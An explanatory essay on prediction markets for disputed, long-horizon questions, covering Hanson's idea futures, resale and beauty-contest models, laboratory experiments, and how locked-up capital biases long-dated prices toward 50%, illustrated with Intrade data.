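# Prediction markets on disputed questions that take years to settle

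## What a prediction market is, and why some questions take years to settle

In a prediction market, people trade contracts, much like shares, that pay out if a stated event happens and are worthless if it does not. Observers read the price as a probability, so if a contract that pays one dollar costs 60 cents, they take the event to have roughly a 60% chance. The University of Iowa has run such markets on American elections since 1988, and a few companies have tried using them to predict their own sales and whether they will meet deadlines.

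Prediction markets have also become a large business in the last few years. Trading on those registered with the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average of five new contracts listed a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025. Most of the money goes on questions that settle quickly. Sport reportedly makes up more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the leading exchanges, and a football match is over the same evening. A market on the climate of 2050 would work the same way, but its traders would have to wait a quarter of a century for their money.

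### From a bet to a price

A prediction market is easiest to understand by starting with an ordinary bet. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) has John bet Mary $5 at even odds that it will rain next Monday. They don't fully trust each other, so each gives $5 to a third person, Frank, who will pay the $10 to the winner. John has in effect paid $5 for a slip of paper worth $10 if it rains, and Mary has paid $5 for a slip worth $10 if it doesn't. A bank could take Frank's place and sell both slips together to anyone for $10. The bank would run no risk, because exactly one of the slips will be worth $10. Mary would no longer need John in particular, because she could buy a pair, keep the dry-weather slip and sell the other to the highest bidder.

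On present-day exchanges, a YES contract pays one dollar if the event occurs, and a NO contract pays one dollar if it does not. One of each makes a complete set, which is always worth one dollar when the question settles. On Polymarket, an exchange that keeps its accounts on a blockchain, traders can turn a dollar into a complete set or a complete set back into a dollar. Exactly one dollar of collateral backs each set, according to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, and that dollar stays there until someone returns the set or the question settles. Registered American exchanges also require traders to cover their positions in full, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*.

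The complete set ties the two prices together. If YES cost 32 cents and NO cost 60, anyone could buy both for 92 cents and cash them in for a dollar. People who notice will keep buying until the prices add up to about a dollar again.

Traders find one another through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). Suppose the best bid for YES is 34 cents and the best ask is 40. Polymarket then displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the last traded price, which in a quiet market may be weeks old. The exchange also uses the book to create new contracts. If one person bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO, the two bids add up to a dollar, so the exchange takes the money and issues a YES contract to the first person and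 a NO contract to the second.

A market settles once an authorised person or body decides the answer. Each winning contract then pays a dollar, and losing contracts pay nothing. Polymarket can also divide the dollar between the two sides, and Hanson wanted his judges to be able to do the same, so that a verdict 98% in favour of a claim would pay 98 cents. Traders who don't want to wait can sell their contracts before the market settles.

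People read a YES price of 32 cents as a 32% chance because traders who disagree with that estimate expect to profit by trading. To a trader who thinks the chance is 40%, a YES contract is worth 40 cents on average, since it pays a dollar four times in ten and nothing the other six. At 32 cents she expects to gain 8 cents on each contract, so she buys YES. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% buys NO, which costs 68 cents and is worth 80 cents to him. Her buying pushes the price of YES up and his pushes it down. The price stops moving when the two balance, and people take it as the traders' combined estimate.

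The reading is only approximate. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that every trader stakes a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap, and that budgets are unrelated to opinions. A dollar buys about three YES contracts at 32 cents but only about one and a half NO contracts at 68 cents, so the numbers of contracts match only if 32% of the money is on YES. This implies only that 32% of traders put the chance above 32% and the rest put it below. The average belief could be as low as about 10%, if the first group is barely above 32% and the rest are at zero, or as high as about 54%, if the first group is certain and the rest are just under 32%. (In general it lies between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price.) Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case, because real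 traders dislike risk and stake more the further the price lies from their own view. Under one standard model of risk aversion, logarithmic utility, the price exactly equals the average belief weighted by traders' wealth. Under other models the price was usually within a percentage point or so of the average belief, provided that opinions spanned no more than about ten points. The exceptions were prices close to zero or a dollar, widely scattered opinions, and markets where something limits the volume of trade. At least one of these is likely to apply to a question that divides experts for decades.

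### Idea futures

Hanson mainly wanted markets on disputed scientific questions, a proposal he called "idea futures". Between 1990 and 1995 he presented it at a conference on gambling in London and in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, the journal *Social Epistemology* and *Wired*, according to his own bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*.

Hanson complained that researchers win posts and money for what insiders find persuasive today, and that being proved right twenty years later is little help to someone who failed to get tenure in the meantime. Reviewers lose nothing if a paper or grant they approved turns out to be wrong. He thought the problem got worse when a question began to matter for policy, because newspapers go to the scientists most prone to exaggerate and the public loses sight of what most experts think. A bet at least takes money from people who are wrong. Hanson found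 a precedent from about 1651, when the chemical physicians challenged the established doctors, who kept them out of the British schools. They proposed to divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by lot, have each party treat its half, and count the funerals, for a stake of 300 florins.

Hanson's model for slower questions was the corn futures market. Today's price for corn to be delivered in nine months is an estimate of what corn will cost then, made by people who lose money if they misjudge it. If scientific opinion also eventually settles, a market could produce what Hanson's article *Idea Futures* (1992) calls "an immediate consensus about future consensus". One of his examples was a coupon worth a dollar if a person landed on Mars by 2020. A price of 23 cents would have implied about a 23% chance of a landing.

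The arrangements Hanson had in mind were fairly simple. Someone words a claim, a judging organisation agrees to rule on it at some date, a bank issues the contracts, and anybody may trade. Newspapers print the odds as they print share prices. A foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino can put money into a market on the question without choosing which laboratory to fund. A professor who dismisses the odds can expect someone to ask whether he has bet against them. Hanson wrote on a web page in 1996 that the odds would serve as "our best expert consensus".

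Such a contract pays according to what the judges decide, so its price is strictly a forecast of their verdict. Hanson accepted this. He left open whether the opinion people eventually converge on is the truth, and said only that it was hard to think of a better estimate of truth on which to base rewards. His assumption that opinions do converge was easier to challenge. He thought that most scientific controversies end clearly enough to settle a bet, but he also wanted historians to check this against a random sample of questions from several centuries ago, because some old disputes may have lapsed without a winner when their concepts fell out of use.

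Hanson's main example was continental drift. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, his contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an intellectual outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. In Hanson's version, Wegener opens a market on the theory, which an official body of geologists will judge in a century. He then offers a token bet at odds of one to four. This means he bids 20 cents for YES, publicly stating that the theory has at least one chance in five. His opponents can no longer rely on silence or ridicule. They must either let the 20% stand, along with what it implies about the importance of his research, or put up enough money to drive it down. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's peers found the theory plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. In this market, they can buy YES. As the evidence comes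 in, the price rises, and Wegener or his children can sell at a profit.

This is an attractive answer to ridicule, but it looks less attractive as an investment. A geologist in 1915 who was certain that Wegener was wrong would pay 80 cents for a NO contract and expect a dollar in 2015, a gain of 25% over a hundred years, or less than a quarter of one percent a year. Hanson meant the stakes to earn interest or be held in shares in the meantime, so the 25% would come on top of an ordinary return, but it is still a small reward for waiting a century. Wegener himself died thirty years before his profession accepted his theory.

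### Distant, disputed and unknowable answers

Questions can take years to settle for different reasons. One is that the answer is a long way off, as with whether the world in 2050 will be more than two degrees warmer than it was before industrialisation. Hardly anyone doubts that this question will have an answer, or that scientists can find it by measuring temperatures much as they do now. If the baseline and data source are fixed in advance, a market on the question mostly needs patient traders and an exchange that still exists in 2050.

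The origin of Covid-19 is a question about a past event. The virus either reached people from infected animals or escaped during research. People who have studied the evidence disagree about which happened. No set date will settle the question, so waiting helps only if new evidence turns up. The hard part for a market is finding a judge whose verdict both sides would accept.

There are also facts that nobody may ever learn. Hanson's example is what someone had for breakfast ten years ago. The question has a definite answer, but very likely no trace of it is left, so waiting longer or judging more fairly would not help a market settle it.

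It is often impossible to say in advance whether a question will ever be settled. The origin of Covid-19 may never be. Hanson proposed adding one more possible verdict, that the question is "too vague to judge", so that people could bet on the answer conditional on there being one. He recognized that this fails when opinions never converge and it also never becomes clear that they won't.

A question is contested in the scientific sense when people who know the evidence disagree about the answer. It is politically sensitive when people mind which answer comes out, or mind that anyone is betting on it at all. The mass of the neutrino was an open question in 1990, but it was not politically sensitive. The Policy Analysis Market planned in 2003 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was politically sensitive even though one possible contract merely concerned the growth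 of Egypt's non-oil output over the following year. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) recounts that critics attacked the scheme as "terrorism futures" and its backers gave it up with little resistance. American law still allows the CFTC to bar contracts that involve terrorism, assassination or war, and under the rule it proposed in June 2026 it would be "highly likely" to find them against the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service.

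The origin of Covid-19 is both disputed and politically sensitive. People who disagree about the evidence have a reason to trade with one another. The political sensitivity affects who may run the market, who is willing to be seen trading in it, and whether anyone will trust whoever judges the outcome.

A market on a slow question has three problems. The most obvious is that money held in a contract for decades can't be used for anything else. The market also attracts few traders. Hanson pointed out that a long-running question produces little news in any one year, so traders have less to earn by following it closely. Finally, someone has to decide the outcome, and the losing side will have a strong motive to call the decision biased.

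People have little reason to bet on an event that would make their winnings useless. Hanson doubted that many people would bet on a nuclear war destroying most of civilisation, because they could not rely on a bank being there to pay them. He also doubted that many would bet on technology soon making everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it would. A low price on either contract would therefore be very weak evidence that traders thought the event unlikely.

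## How a price can carry information before the answer is known

A trader can make money on a long-running question without waiting for the answer. Suppose a YES contract on a warming question about 2050 costs 40 cents, and a climatologist estimates the chance at 55% from her measurements. She buys at 40 cents and publishes. Other traders read her paper, and if it convinces them, they buy too, until the price reaches about 55 cents. She then sells, keeps 15 cents a contract and leaves the market more than twenty years before it settles. Her buyers can do the same when new evidence appears. Only traders who still hold contracts at the end need a verdict from the judges.

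Hanson compared such contracts with forty-year bonds, which fifty-year-olds buy without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell them at any time. Under his proposal, the judges' fee would come out of the contracts that people still held on the judging date, so once a controversy had died down most traders would rather sell than wait. The comparison with bonds is a little generous, though. A bond's issuer promises a fixed sum, and usually yearly interest, so a buyer can work out roughly what the bond is worth. A buyer of a contract on a disputed question has to form an opinion about the answer, or about what the next buyer will pay.

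### The neutrino laboratory

Hanson's fullest example of resale is an invented company, Gung Ho Labs, which trades in a market on the mass of the neutrino that a foundation has subsidised with millions of dollars. The price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts, a unit physicists use for particle masses. The company estimates that two researchers could find out in three years for about $300,000. They do the work and keep the result secret. By then the implied chance has fallen to 4%, but their experiment puts it at no more than 0.1%. The company quietly buys NO, which pushes the implied chance down to 2.5%. It then publishes the result and spends a few months persuading other physicists that the experiment is sound. When the implied chance has fallen to 0.7%, it starts to sell. It makes $400,000 from its trades, $100,000 more than the research cost.

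The company made most of the available profit without waiting for a verdict. It bought NO contracts at between 96 and 97.5 cents, or about 96.75 on average, and sold them at 99.3, gaining about 2.5 cents a contract. Holding them until settlement would have earned a little over 3 cents.

At the same prices, traders have little to gain because the odds are already lopsided. With a profit of 2.5 cents per contract, making $400,000 takes nearly 16 million contracts, which cost about $15 million. A laboratory with a $300,000 research budget would need fifty times that amount to trade with, and would earn less than 3% on the money it staked. Hanson saw that too few people might bet on a near-certainty for so small a gain. He proposed letting traders also stake those contracts on other questions, so that the same money could earn a higher average return. It is easier to pay for research by trading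 when the answer is less certain. If a result lifted a price from 50 cents to 80, the company could make its $400,000 with well under a million dollars, provided that its own buying didn't move the price much.

The company also needed to persuade other physicists. If they had rejected the experiment, the company would have had to sell at a loss or keep its money in the contracts for the long term.

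### How far a price should move

The amount of news a price can reflect over the life of a question has a limit, which can be calculated. A price is unbiased if it equals the average of the prices that might follow it tomorrow. Ignoring interest, if traders expected a price of 52 cents tomorrow, they would buy at 50 today until the gap closed. Changes in an unbiased price are unpredictable, so a rise today doesn't help predict whether the price will rise or fall tomorrow.

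Now take a contract that starts at price p, measured in dollars. It ends at 1 with probability p and at 0 with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance between start and finish is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The distance from start to finish is also the sum of the daily changes. Squaring that sum gives the square of each daily change plus the products of changes on different days. The products average to zero because earlier changes don't predict later ones. So the squared daily changes must add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question settles.

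*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the rule with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance that both will be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, a squared change of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

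By this rule, a figure of Hanson's is about right. He claimed that a question that starts at 50% and takes ten years to resolve should have price changes of around 1.5% a day, about the same as shares. By "resolve" he meant that traders end up more than 90% certain nine times out of ten. If the price finishes at 90 or 10 cents, it has moved 40 cents from its start, so the squared daily changes, in dollars, add up to 0.16 on average. Ten years contain about 2,520 trading days, so a typical daily change is the square root of 0.16/2,520, or 0.8 cents, which is 1.6% of a 50-cent price. A question that ended in complete certainty would give 2%.

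If the question takes a century, the same total is spread over ten times as many days. The typical daily change falls by a factor of the square root of ten, to a quarter of a cent, or 0.5% of the price.

The reward for research falls faster than that. Suppose that every 1,000 contracts bought raise the price by a cent, and that a researcher learns the coming year's news before anybody else. On the ten-year question, a typical year's news is worth about 13 cents, so she can buy some 12,600 contracts before the price reaches its new level. Her average discount is 6 cents, and she makes about $800. On the century-long question, a year's news is worth 4 cents, so she can buy only 4,000 contracts at an average discount of 2 cents, making $80 from research that costs the same.

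Hanson expected traders to prefer questions that settle sooner for this reason, much as doctoral students don't write theses on whether the universe is infinite. He hoped that funders would subsidise markets on a few fundamental questions, and that traders would use conditional bets to link those questions to smaller ones, so that some of the subsidy reached people working on problems they could solve.

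These are averages, and evidence rarely arrives at a steady rate. A market on continental drift might have stayed near 20 cents for forty years and then climbed towards a dollar within a decade. Whoever found the decisive evidence could have earned as much as on a question that settled quickly. But a trader who bought in 1920 because he was sure such evidence existed would have waited decades for the price to rise.

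### Testing a price before the answer is in

The rule holds over any period, not just up to settlement, so it can also test prices before the answer is known. If prices are unbiased, the sum of the squared price changes over a period should match, on average, the fall in p(1 − p) over that period. A price that keeps swinging while traders become no more certain is moving too much.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair. After they removed very rapid changes that looked like noise from individual trades, the two quantities were close to equal. They also applied the test to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Those forecasters revised their forecasts about 20% too much. The comparison favours markets, but the market prices came from sporting events, where news is plentiful and the result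 is always known soon.

For a single slow question, the test is weak. If a price starts at 50%, its squared changes must add up to more than 2.69 before it can be rejected as irrational at the usual 5% level. A price that jumped back and forth between 40 and 60 cents would have to jump 68 times to reach that total. The test can't detect too little movement in a single market at all. A price may stay at 30 cents for ten years because no important evidence has appeared or because nobody is paying attention, and the price record alone isn't enough to tell which.

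Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. On a century-long question, most days' news is very weak evidence. If the same pattern holds there, the price will move too much in ordinary years and too slowly after a decisive discovery. The slow response would hurt a trader who had bought before the discovery and needed to sell soon after it.

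### When leaving early pays

Resale works only if other people change their minds in time. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an event is 60%, and the contract costs 50 cents. She will need her money back in two years, and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Her 50 cents would grow to 50 × 1.05² = 55.1 cents, so the contract has to be worth more than that on average when she sells. If other traders have come round to her view by then, she gets 60 cents. If they haven't, she gets her 50 cents back. With q as the chance that they come round, she needs

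50 + 10q > 55.1,

which means that q must be above about 51%. She can be entirely right about the event and still have no reason to buy. Anyone whose estimate is too close to the price to repay the wait, on either side, is in what economists call the no-trade region.

The longer she has to wait before selling, the more likely it must be that others will come to agree with her. If she could sell after one year, a 25% chance would be enough. After three years, she would need a 79% chance. After four years, her 50 cents would have grown to nearly 61 elsewhere, so the trade would leave her worse off even if everybody was certain to agree with her.

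She could also hope for new evidence, but on a slow question there won't be much of it. If she and the other traders agree about what any new finding would mean, she can expect the price to close the gap between 50 and 60 cents only as fast as the uncertainty p(1 − p) shrinks. On a ten-year question with steady news, a fifth of the uncertainty will be gone after two years, so she can expect to gain 2 cents. On a century-long question, she can expect a fifth of a cent over the same period. Both gains are well below the 5.1 cents she gives up, so in practice she is betting that other people will soon accept the evidence she already has.

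Those people face the same problem when they buy from her. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, modelled a market in which a trader with private information about a distant event may appear in each period but can't stay until the event. Such a trader buys on good news only if a later informed trader is likely to push the price up before she has to leave. That later trader needs another one after him, and so on until the event. If this chain is likely to break at some point, traders before that point have no reason to buy. Suppose no informed trader would buy with ten years to go. Then a trader who has to sell at that point won't buy with twelve years to go, so a trader who has to sell with twelve years to go won't buy earlier either. Dow and Gorton found that informed traders stay out of the market until the event is close enough, and until then the price doesn't reflect what they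 know.

This is a serious problem for the idea that traders who can resell their contracts don't need to be patient. The traditional argument works backwards from a contract's last owner. She cares about the answer, so the owner before her cares about what she will pay, and so on, until even someone who holds the contract for five minutes trades as if he cared about the answer. This holds only if there are informed buyers at every step, and a market with few traders may not have them.

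### What short-term traders choose to study

Even with many informed traders, a market may reflect only part of the available information. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models an asset whose value is the sum of two unknown quantities, when each speculator has time to study only one. For a question about temperatures in 2050, one quantity might be future emissions and the other the strength of the climate's response to them. Each speculator's order goes through either early or slightly later, at random, and then all the speculators sell at once.

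If the true value comes out before speculators sell, they can profit by studying whatever the others have neglected, because the price doesn't yet reflect it. When emissions and the climate's response are equally informative, half the speculators study each, and the price reflects both.

If speculators sell before the true value is known, the incentive reverses. An early buyer who has studied emissions makes money when later buyers who have also studied emissions push the price higher. A lone expert on the climate's response would earn nothing despite being right, because nobody else would trade on her knowledge before she sold. Speculators may therefore all study the same thing. Froot and colleagues showed that it may even have no bearing on the value, as long as enough of them study it.

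The result depends on the model's assumption that speculators sell to dealers who have no information of their own. If a new group of informed traders bought the asset instead and held it to the end, they would want to know about both quantities, and the price would reflect both again. Froot and colleagues didn't think this would solve the problem in many real markets, because it assumes that the new traders are certain to stay. They pointed out that a fund manager can hardly justify this year's salary by promising gains in ten years' time. But in markets for long-dated contracts, informed buyers who are willing to hold until settlement give other traders a reason to study the question itself, even if most traders sell earlier.

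### Guessing what other people will guess

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average of all the entrants. A sensible entrant therefore ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that they are trying to do the same.

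Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, worked out what happens to a price when traders try to guess what other traders think. In their simplest example, each trader has two estimates of an asset's value, a public one that everybody has seen and a private one of her own. If the two are equally reliable, her best guess at the value is halfway between them. But when she guesses what the average trader thinks, she gives her private estimate a weight of only a quarter, because the others have seen the public estimate but not her private one.

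Each further round of resale dilutes private information again. If w is the weight that a trader would give her private estimate when guessing the value itself, and k is the number of rounds left, then

price = (1 − wᵏ) × public estimate + wᵏ × true value.

The true value appears in the formula because errors in private estimates cancel out over many traders. If an asset is worth 70 cents, the public estimate is 30 cents and w is one half, the price is 50 cents with one round left, 40 with two, 35 with three, and barely above 30 with ten. Together the traders know enough to put the value at 70 cents, and their average guess would be 50, but the early prices reflect almost none of this.

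Traders in the simple example learn nothing from the price. Allen and colleagues also built a fuller model in which each generation of traders sees all past prices, holds the asset for one period and sells to the next. The price was still biased towards public information, and it responded to changes in the asset's value more slowly than average opinion did.

This is a problem for Hanson's hope that geologists who privately found continental drift plausible would buy YES. It was public knowledge in 1915 that leading geologists thought the theory impossible. A sympathetic geologist who planned to sell in five years would have had to consider what the next buyer would think, and that buyer would know the official view but not the private doubts about it. The price could therefore have stayed low even if many traders doubted the official view.

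### Reasons for more optimism

The pessimistic result depends on Allen and colleagues' assumption that trades made for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash, are independent from one period to the next. In *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading*, Cespa and Vives (2015) assumed instead that such trades persist, so that heavy buying of this kind now makes it likely later. They found that the market can then settle into either of two stable states.

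In the better state, informed traders trade aggressively on what they know. Today's price already reflects most of their information, so they face less uncertainty about the price at which they will sell, which makes aggressive trading safer. The price can then be closer to the truth than average opinion is. In the worse state, informed traders hold back, which makes the resale price hard to predict, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to hold back. The better state is possible only when public information is neither very poor nor very precise. In the model, the better state comes with heavy trading and little disagreement, and the worse state with light trading and a lot of disagreement. A neglected market on a bitter controversy looks more like the worse state.

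A price can stray from average opinion even when traders are patient. In *Dynamic Trading and Asset Prices*, Cespa and Vives (2012) studied investors who are free to hold to the end, in a market where no one can know part of the final value. These investors still speculate on short-term movements. If uninformed trades usually reverse, the investors take the other side and wait for the reversal. The price then ends up further from the truth than their average opinion, so a poll of them would be a better forecast. If uninformed trades persist, the investors follow the trend, and the price is the better forecast.

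Which case applies to a disputed question depends on who the uninformed traders are. Their demand is persistent if they are campaigners who buy YES out of conviction and never sell, but not if they buy after a headline and sell a week later. Cespa and Vives cite evidence of persistence from the stock market, and it is hard to know how far it applies to prediction markets.

### Laboratory markets in which traders leave early

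Experiments let researchers compare a price with a value they know. Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, ran eleven sessions in which volunteers traded shares in three-minute periods. The shares paid a single dividend at the end. Each investor started with 10 shares and 10,000 points of cash, and in one session a point was worth 1.5 US cents. Each investor also had a card stating the dividend they would receive, which could differ from other investors' dividends.

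In some sessions the investors held their shares until the dividend arrived. In others the dividend was due after period 30, but the experimenters told everybody that the session would probably end sooner. The volunteers could work this out for themselves, because they had signed up for two to three hours and had already spent about an hour and a half on instructions and practice. If the session did end early, each share paid the average forecast of the next period's price. A separate group of volunteers made these forecasts and earned money for accuracy. The investors therefore knew what their shares would eventually pay but could expect to leave with somebody's guess about the price. (Some prediction markets pay traders on later prices or forecasts by design.)

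When investors could wait for the dividend, prices generally settled close to the value it implied. In one such session, however, the price rose to 320 even though everybody knew that no dividend could be more than 300. Hirota and Sunder suspected that some of the volunteers had misunderstood the rules, and one of them later sold shares for one point because he had forgotten about the dividend.

When investors had to leave early, prices lost their connection with the dividend. In one session the forecasts stayed around 83 almost throughout. In another the price rose so far that the experimenters paid out an average of $138 a person for three hours' work, and they changed the payment rules for later sessions of this type. Investors formed their expectations by projecting recent prices forwards, and no longer reasoned backwards from the dividend. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), in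 *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, found something similar in an experiment on forecasting prices. With short horizons, participants came to share forecasts that extended the latest trend, and these forecasts were self-fulfilling.

The number of resales also matters. Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets*, set up markets with some investors who collected dividends and others who could profit only by selling at a higher price. When only investors who relied on resale were present, prices were more volatile and further from the asset's value, and the error grew with the number of resales left before the asset matured. Prices also rose or fell depending on whether cash was plentiful or scarce.

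Prediction markets have some protection against this. A contract can't be worth more than a dollar, and because a complete set always costs a dollar, extra cash can't raise the prices of YES and NO at once. It can still distort them if it flows mainly to one side. More importantly, traders in Hirota and Sunder's experiment learned nothing about the dividend while the market was open. On a real question, evidence may arrive before a trader leaves, which gives later buyers a reason to correct the price.

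Hirota and Sunder suggested, but didn't run, a variation that would restore part of the connection. The session would have a 10% chance of ending after each of periods 10 to 14, and the shares would pay their dividend if it reached period 15, so investors would have an even chance of receiving the real value. Questions with no fixed date can resemble this. A document that settles most of the doubt about the origin of Covid-19 might turn up in any year. For the trader with a 60% estimate who can wait two years, a decisive discovery would be as good as a change of opinion, since she expects a contract that costs 50 cents to be worth 60 on average once the answer is known. But she would still need the chance of one or the other happening within two years to be above 51%.

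## How locked-up money distorts long-dated prices

A trader who can't rely on finding a buyer has to plan on holding her contract until the question settles. She then has to compare the payout with what her money could have earned elsewhere, and on a ten-year question this comparison rules out most trades. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which trades are still worth making and how losing the others affects the price.

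### The no-trade region

Let b be the amount that a dollar would grow to elsewhere by the time the question settles. A YES contract at price p costs p dollars, which would otherwise have become pb. A trader who puts the chance of the event at q expects to receive q dollars from the contract, so she buys YES only if

q > pb.

A NO contract costs 1 − p, which would have become (1 − p)b, and she expects to receive 1 − q from it. She buys NO only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

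q < 1 − (1 − p)b.

If her belief lies between these two limits, she is in the no-trade region.

Suppose the wait is ten years and money earns 5% a year elsewhere, so b is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63. At a price of 50 cents, only people who put the chance above 81% buy YES, and only people who put it below 19% buy NO. If every trader put the chance at 75%, none would have a reason to push the price above 50 cents.

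Locked-up money also limits the price itself. Someone certain of the event expects a dollar in ten years, which is worth 1/b, or 61 cents, today. She won't pay more than that for YES, and someone certain that the event won't happen won't pay more than 61 cents for NO. Since YES and NO together cost a dollar, both can attract buyers only when the price of YES is between 39 and 61 cents.

At any price between those limits, the no-trade region is b − 1 wide, which here is 63 percentage points. A buyer of YES and a buyer of NO together put in a dollar and get a dollar back, but elsewhere that dollar would have grown to $1.63. Both can expect to beat that return only if their estimates of the chance differ by more than 63 points. Once b reaches 2, their estimates would have to differ by more than 100 points, which is impossible. At 5% a year, b reaches 2 after a little over 14 years.

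| Years to settlement, at 5% a year | Beliefs that lead to no trade at 50 cents | Prices that can attract both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% to 53% | 5 to 95 cents |
| 2 | 45% to 55% | 9 to 91 cents |
| 5 | 36% to 64% | 22 to 78 cents |
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 39 to 61 cents |
| 15 | all | none |

A market opened today on the climate of 2050 would be far beyond the last row. If its contracts earned no interest before settlement, nobody who wanted 5% a year and planned to hold until then would trade in it.

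The model has only two dates, purchase and settlement, so it assumes that traders hold to the end. Page and Clemen acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real traders can change their positions at any time. A trader who expects others to adopt her view next month can sensibly buy even if her belief is well inside the no-trade region. But resale doesn't raise the ceiling on the price. If she buys YES at 61 cents with ten years to go, she can sell it five years later for at most 78 cents, the ceiling at that point, which is a return of 5% a year. Paying more than 61 cents makes sense only if a later buyer will accept a lower return than she does.

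### Why prices lean towards 50%

The cost of waiting depends on how much money a trader has to put in, and the two sides of a contract rarely put in the same amount. Antweiler (2012) argued in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that this biases the price as well as reducing trade.

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 20% chance and the question will settle in a year. If YES costs 18 cents, a buyer can expect to gain 11%. If YES costs 22 cents, a trader can buy NO for 78 cents when it is worth 80, but the expected gain is only 2.6%. Traders who can get 5% elsewhere will correct the first error and ignore the second. They will buy YES when its price falls below about 19 cents, but will buy NO only when the price of YES rises above about 24. The price of YES can therefore be 4 cents too high but only 1 cent too low. For an event with an 80% chance, the reverse is true, and the price can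 be anywhere between about 76 and 81 cents.

In general, if everyone agrees on a chance q, the middle of this range is

½ + (q − ½)/b.

Waiting therefore moves the middle of the price range toward 50 cents, dividing its distance from 50 by b. For the 20% event, the middle is about 21 cents with a year to go. With ten years to go, the range runs from 12 to 51 cents, and its middle is 32.

Antweiler's own model assumes that traders dislike risk and disagree with one another. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) sets out the model's equations, in which the wait effectively cuts the winner's prize from a dollar to 1/b dollars. The price has the same limits as in Page and Clemen's model, 39 and 61 cents in the ten-year example.

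Page and Clemen reached the lean towards 50% by a slightly different route. At a YES price of 80 cents and a b of 1.1, the no-trade region runs from 78% to 88%, which is two points below the price and eight above it. More people will probably give up buying YES than NO, which by itself would push the price down. But Page and Clemen's traders each stake a fixed budget, as Manski's did. A dollar buys five NO contracts and only one and a quarter YES contracts, so each person who gives up buying NO takes away four times as many contracts. If opinions are equally common on both sides of the price, the two effects cancel and the price doesn't move.

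The wait moves the price because opinions usually aren't equally common on both sides of it. With fixed budgets, the price is closer to 50% than the median trader's belief is, even without a wait. If the price is 80% and most opinions cluster around that median, more traders have beliefs just above 80% than just below it. The wait then removes more demand for YES than for NO, and the price falls. Page and Clemen proved this for small costs of waiting and simulated larger ones with 10,000 imaginary traders. The price moved towards 50% whether or not the traders disliked risk, and it moved furthest when their average belief was near 0% or 100%.

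### Trading records from Intrade

To see whether real prices behave this way, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets that opened on the exchange Intrade between 2002 and 2007. More than half of the markets were about sport, 302 were about politics, and the rest covered subjects such as the economy and the Academy Awards. Many were about the same event, like the markets on which states George W. Bush would win in 2004, so the researchers sorted them into 597 groups and drew ten trades at random from each. This kept the presidential election from dominating the sample.

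Contracts that cost 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts that cost 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. This is a longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events are overpriced and those on likely events are underpriced. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices in other markets differed only slightly from the payout rates.

The bias was also stronger in trades made more than 100 days before a market ended than in later trades. This was true of both political and non-political markets, as the theory predicts. Trading volume made no significant difference.

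These markets lasted about seven months on average, and the longest ran for less than two years. Extending the trend further gives strange results. According to Maresca, the curve that Page and Clemen fitted to their data implies an error of more than 30 points for 5% and 95% events two years away. The records are good evidence that prices are less accurate when settlement is several months away, but they can't be used to correct prices in a market that will run for decades.

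The bias also looks too large for ordinary interest to explain. When YES cost 20 cents, a NO contract cost 80 and paid 84.7 on average, a gain of 5.9%. A YES contract at 80 cents gained 9.3% on average, or 16% in politics. Buyers who held these contracts for the whole life of an average market would have earned roughly 11%, 17% and 24% a year, respectively. Most trades happened after the market had been open for a while, so the actual annual returns were probably higher. Traders who wanted 5% a year should have kept buying these contracts until prices rose enough to remove the extra return.

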